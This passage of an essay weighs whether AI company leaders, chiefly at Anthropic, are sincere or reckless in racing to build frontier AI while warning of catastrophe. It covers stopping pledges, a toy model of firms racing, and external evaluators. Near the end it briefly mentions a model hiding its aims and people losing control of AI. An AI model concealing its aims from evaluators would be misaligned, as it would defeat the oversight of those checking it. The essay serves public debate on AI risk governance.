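| Safety measures that cost them their lead | Avoid them | Avoid them | Accept the ones that work |
| An enforceable stop by all companies | Oppose it | Oppose it | Support it, unless they think the benefits alone justify the risk |
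| Evidence that their own work raises the risk | Carry on | Carry on | Change course or leave |

Coxon wrote that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press and "express fear privately". A marketing campaign would produce the opposite. Marks's remark about senior staff is consistent with this, but the pattern he noticed also has a more ordinary explanation. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, so the longest-serving staff were already worried when they joined.

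Amodei was already working on AI's risks in 2016, five years before he and six others left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Häggström notes that in 2023 Amodei put the risk at 10 to 25%. Hubinger's remark that his employer has no plan also seems unlikely to be advertising, since it helped to provoke Newport, who endorsed Gary Marcus's call for a boycott of Anthropic and OpenAI.

Investors, however, did not seem to mind. Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and the market valued the company at about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in November. The warning proves little either way, because companies include many such warnings to protect themselves from lawsuits. But the valuation suggests that talk of extinction harms an AI company less than one might expect, so the talk alone is weak evidence of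 sincerity. The private fear, the early start and the damaging admissions are better evidence, and together they make it hard to believe that Hubinger, Marks and Amodei are pretending.

It is harder to say whether they are reckless. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz, who has followed the company closely, agrees that it sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term. He adds that it sometimes doesn't, and that in some cases circumstances forced it to act as it did.

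People can act recklessly on a sincere belief. A drunk driver, for example, may believe that he drives better after a few drinks. If the people who build AI think that taking part lowers the risk, they need good grounds for that belief.

### "Someone else will build it"

Häggström considers why the leaders of AI companies carry on, though he warns that guessing at other people's psychology is fraught. They must know about the danger, because they have talked about it for years. In 2023 Altman described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". Häggström suggests four motives: the belief that someone else will do it if they don't, the belief that humanity needs their company to get there first, a macho confidence that they can handle it, and commercial pressure. He thinks all four play a part, but insists that explaining their behaviour doesn't excuse it.

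The thought about someone else can be turned into an argument:

1. If our company stopped, another would build the same AI about as soon and about as dangerously.
2. So stopping would not make anyone safer.
3. It is permissible to do something dangerous if refusing would not make anyone safer.
4. So our company may carry on.

The premise that others would build advanced AI anyway is partly true. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so if one closed, the others would soon reach the same point. But even a few months of extra safety research might be worth having. Altman put the premise more fatalistically in 2019, saying that "technology happens because it is possible". People can also choose not to do what is possible, as the moratorium on mirror bacteria shows.

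The premise about permission, that someone may do a harmful thing if others would do it anyway, is much weaker. It would excuse a hired killer whose client has another killer on call, and every prison camp guard who would be replaced if he quit. On this premise, nobody in a group large enough to replace any member would be responsible for the harm the group does.

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a more sympathetic case in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons. He thinks the work is wrong, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man without his scruples who will do the research faster. Williams thought that a theory on which George should obviously take the job leaves out the fact that it matters to George what he himself does. One can accept that and still feel the pull of the argument for taking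 the job. George's case is stronger than the hired killer's because he would develop the weapons more slowly than his replacement.

### The careful developer

AI companies that worry about catastrophe mostly rely on the same difference. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei describes a "middle way" between two mistakes. People who refuse to build AI lose its benefits or leave it to authoritarian states, while people who build it too fast are reckless. Anthropic's founders thought they could lower the total risk compared with a world in which their company didn't exist. Their argument needs these premises:

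1. Somebody will build powerful AI soon whatever we do.
2. The danger depends heavily on how carefully people build it.
3. We are more careful than those who would take our place.
4. Our care lowers the risk by more than our competing raises it.

Amodei defends the premise about care at the start of *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that safeguards affect whether a terrorist can use a model to make a weapon, and that careful training affects whether people lose control of it. This is surely right for present models, and Mowshowitz agrees, but he doubts that careful management will be enough for superintelligence. Hubinger's statement is also relevant here. If nobody has a plan for aligning a superintelligence, a careful company may build one as dangerous as a careless company's, just as a careful surgeon would do no better than a careless one at an operation nobody knows how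 to perform.

A company's belief that it is the most careful deserves suspicion because its rivals believe the same. Häggström recounts that DeepMind's founders set out to create superintelligence for the good of humanity. OpenAI's founders had a similar ideal but distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and later xAI distrusted OpenAI. If five companies each think they are the most careful, at least four are wrong. *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (Chivers, 2026) reports Coxon's statement that Anthropic's staff believe theirs is the only responsible company and race for that reason. Coxon also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helps people justify pushing ahead.

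The same history counts against the premise about competition. Each company founded out of distrust of the last one added another competitor. Amodei helped lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, which showed everyone else how much a larger model could do.

### Influence from the front

Amodei's main answer is that a leading company can show that responsible practices are possible and make its rivals want to copy them. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and distinguishes it from rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of one of these practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done this, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

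This mechanism is plausible and may explain some of what rivals have done. But it works best for practices that are easy to copy and attractive to employees. A rival would need a stronger reason than gaining a few recruits to adopt a practice that would make it fall behind in the race.

Amodei admits that the leading company has the most influence but also speeds up the field by leading. He adds in a footnote that a company can exert some influence from behind. Mowshowitz argues in response that if a company in second place can pull others up, it doesn't need to race for first. He also thinks that what Anthropic calls the top is still "woefully inadequate".

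ABC7 New York's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reported that in September, within a day or so of Amodei's call for a slowdown, Altman wrote that AI development "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Amodei could claim this as a success. But Altman was also writing within a week of Coxon's resignation, which more than 100 million people had seen, so it is impossible to tell which of the two moved him. Coxon got that audience because he had worked at the frontier and because colleagues still there backed him up. This supports the idea that insiders have influence, though Coxon used his by leaving.

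### Do the benefits justify it?

Amodei started out as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would become the best way to find treatments. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

By Jones's cutoffs for γ = 2, a 10% risk would be too high if AI brought only fast growth, but acceptable if it also halved the death rate. The case for taking that risk therefore depends on the cures. Even if the cures justify it, Amodei has shown only that the gamble is a good one, and other people have not agreed to it.

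The appeal to benefits is also hard to reconcile with the claim that someone else will build AI anyway. If a rival would build the same AI just as soon, the rival would deliver the cures too, so a company that uses this claim to excuse the risk can't also take credit for the benefits. It can claim only the difference it makes, such as somewhat safer AI or somewhat earlier cures. But earlier cures mean a faster race, so a company that claims to bring them much sooner can usually claim less improvement in safety.

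Amodei's opposition to stopping AI development doesn't rest only on what rivals might do. An enforced worldwide stop would remove his worry that authoritarian states might build AI first, but he would still see the benefits as a reason to continue and believe that people can build AI safely.

### Staying, joining and leaving

Whether a company should be in the race is a different question from whether one person should work there. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained his own choice in November 2025, when he left the funder Open Philanthropy for Anthropic. He thought advanced AI had a double-digit probability of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone. He joined anyway, to help shape the character of Anthropic's models. His position is consistent, because someone can think that governments should not let a company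 build this technology and also that, while they do, its models should have a good character.

Whether people who acknowledge the risk may carry on depends a great deal on the kind of work they do. Coxon worked on pretraining, which makes models more capable, so by staying he would have been speeding up the thing he feared. Hubinger works on alignment. If he left, Anthropic would probably build its models at much the same speed and understand them less well. So it may have been right for Coxon to leave and Hubinger to stay, even though they agree about the danger.

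Safety researchers can also do harm by staying in their jobs. A technique that makes a model behave well enough to sell also brings in money for the next, more dangerous model. A respected safety team can reassure politicians and recruits who would otherwise be alarmed. These effects are real but hard to measure, and they depend on how the researchers behave. Hubinger provided very little such reassurance when he told the public that his employer had no plan. A safety researcher who can't say such things, or who has never managed to delay a release, has more reason to question whether the job does any good.

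Money and status make all these judgements less reliable. By late November Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees and a market value of about $1 trillion. If employees other than the founders own a tenth of the company (an invented figure), their shares are worth about $20 million each on average. Mills (2026) reported in an August *Scoop* that Amodei was worried about people joining for the wrong reasons and that interviewers ask candidates a blunt question about money. Interviews can turn away people who come for the money, but they can't do much about people who join to reduce the risk and find, three years later, that they would lose a fortune and most of their friends by resigning.

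### When two points saved cost one or three

A careful developer's case for carrying on depends on whether its participation lowers the risk of catastrophe more than it raises it. In an invented example, a careful company lowers the probability of catastrophe by 2 percentage points because it develops better safeguards and its rivals copy them. But by competing, it also makes everyone hurry, which raises the probability.

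If the hurry adds 1 point, the company lowers the risk by 1 point overall, which saves 80 million lives on average. If it adds 3 points, the company raises the risk by 1 point, and 80 million more people die on average. A company that can't tell which of these is true, and thinks there is a probability q that the answer is 3, expects its racing to add

(1 − q) × 1 + q × 3 = 1 + 2q points

This is less than 2 only if q is below one half, so the company should take part only if it thinks the smaller effect is more likely.

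Nobody has measured how much a company's safeguards lower the risk or how much its racing raises it, and the people who estimate these effects have a financial stake in the answer. A small bias is enough to reverse the result. For example, managers might believe that their safeguards remove 2 points of risk and their racing adds 1. If the safeguards actually remove only half a point, the company raises the risk by half a point while its managers sincerely believe they are lowering it.

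### Five firms with the same argument

Now suppose five firms think this way. The risk is 1% if nobody builds the AI and 24% if a single firm does. Each additional firm lowers the risk by 2 percentage points through its safeguards, and raises it by either 1 or 3 points by making everyone hurry.

| Firms racing | Risk if each further firm adds 1 point | Risk if each further firm adds 3 points |
|---|---|---|
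| None | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 24% | 24% |
| 2 | 23% | 25% |
| 3 | 22% | 26% |
| 4 | 21% | 27% |
| 5 | 20% | 28% |

If racing adds 1 point, no firm makes a mistake by racing, because as long as at least one rival is racing, joining lowers the risk and dropping out raises it. So all five race, and humanity faces a 20% risk, although the risk would be 1% if they all stopped. If racing adds 3 points, firms that wrongly believe it adds 1 will still join, and will think they have lowered the risk to 20% when it is 28%.

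Häggström compares the companies' conduct to betraying one's partner in every round of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betrayal whatever the other does. The comparison fails if the five firms care only about the risk. A firm that knew the other four had stopped would then stop too, since a 1% risk is better than a 24% risk. Each firm would need only an assurance that the others will stop. But if a firm also wants profit or the glory of being first, it will be tempted to carry on without competition when the others stop. In that case Häggström's comparison holds, and somebody has to enforce the stop.

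A company's attitude to an enforceable joint stop is therefore strong evidence of whether its leaders race only because others do. If they do, they should be eager for one. Losing the cures AI could bring might be a reason to oppose a permanent stop, but not one that lasts until researchers know how to make the AI safe.

They might also object that China would never agree. Häggström replies that Chinese leaders are probably no more eager than American leaders to destroy the world. That is a fair point about motives, but a government that thinks the risk is tiny could race without wanting to destroy anything, so each side would need a way to check on the other.

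More than 1,100 employees of AI companies came close to this reasoning in *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 28, 2026, that asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. People who feel trapped in a race were asking someone outside it to change the rules, as the five firms ought to do. But an employee risks little by signing beside a thousand others, and tools for pacing would still need an agreement to use them. It would have been a harder test of the signers' beliefs to promise to stop work if their counterparts at other companies did.

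### What carrying on honestly would take

The careful developer's argument works only for a company that is careful and would stop if the argument failed. Outsiders have no reason to take either condition on trust. A company that wants to use the argument should therefore tell the public what its staff believe, let outsiders check its work, support rules that limit it as well as its rivals, and say in advance what would make it stop.

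Anthropic does fairly well on openness. Few employers would let a senior scientist say what Hubinger said. Still, Amodei wrote in his November essay that people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices, and readers have to go to Hubinger's post to learn that nobody yet knows what all of those choices are. These statements are compatible, but the public needs to hear both.

Amodei promised in September to give independent evaluators the same sort of access as employees, and the evaluators had started work by November. He compares them to the supervisors that governments place inside banks, though bank supervisors have legal authority.

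Amodei has asked for binding limits since at least June, when he called for mandatory testing and for government power to block dangerous models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse him of trying to lock in Anthropic's dominance or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. A rule can be good for the public and also bad for a company's rivals, so the details of the rule matter more than the accusation. In October, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) judged a leaked bill drafted by Anthropic not clearly better than no law, because it would have overridden so much state law. In November, Amodei took a better position than the leaked draft, writing that a federal law should mostly be a minimum that states can exceed, and that companies which obey it should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

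Lifland also wants the government to be able to block models. He expects such decisions to be hard and contested, but prefers them to "trusting the companies to accurately weigh the risks and benefits of their own activities".

paddo takes a harsher view of Amodei's agreement with Coxon. Coxon thought that fixing the problem might take a temporary ban on making models more capable, while Amodei says that pacing doesn't mean halting. On paddo's reading, the two men agree about the danger and disagree about who should be in charge, and Amodei wants to stay at the wheel. There is something in this, but someone who asks the government for the power to block his own products is offering to give up part of the wheel.

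Anthropic's position is weakest on when it would stop. In February it gave up its unilateral pledge to halt development if it couldn't control the risks, as The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) notes. The change follows from the careful developer's argument, since a company that lowers the risk by staying in the race would raise it by leaving. But the pledge was how outsiders could tell whether the company was as careful as it claimed. Anthropic could have kept a conditional version, promising to halt if the other leading companies did.

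Amodei writes, in brackets, in his November essay that "we would stop" if Anthropic ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Outsiders can't tell when a company has come to believe this, and the people who would have to change their minds have a trillion-dollar incentive not to. A usable stopping point would depend on something outsiders can observe. For example, a company might promise not to start training its next model until the evaluators it has invited in agree that they could detect a model hiding its aims.

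### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories object that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. They include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, and numbered more than 1,000 by November 24. On November 19, more than 100 protesters, including Coxon, gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco to demand a ban on self-improving AI.

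Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". That could be true even if Anthropic is also the most careful company, because if it is in front, it will probably be the first to build something that nobody can control. Mowshowitz similarly says that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still not be good enough. The statement's wording is compatible with this, since a company can be unsafe without being worse than its rivals.

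The signatories disagree about what should follow, ranging from safety researchers who want AI to slow down to accelerationists who want it to speed up. The number of names therefore shows how many people distrust Anthropic but is little guide to what they want it to do. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried to show that people can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, and that it remained true to that vision. This answers a charge of hypocrisy, but not the charge that the company is speeding up the race by being careful and successful.

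Amodei gave a better reply on November 30, when he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, because the company's alignment and security fell short of the standard it wanted for that model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are so close together. Roger Dearnaley commented on the post that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from making models more capable to making them safer.

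Lifland estimates that the delay hardly postpones dangerous capabilities, so it does little directly to make the world safer. It is more valuable as evidence about Anthropic, because a six-week delay can lose a company customers even if the field barely slows down. Anthropic also held back because it had not met a standard, which is what a stopping point is supposed to make it do. But Anthropic set that standard and will decide whether it has met it. If its alignment and security are still not good enough in January, it will have to choose between waiting longer and starting anyway, and the embedded evaluators will see which it chooses.
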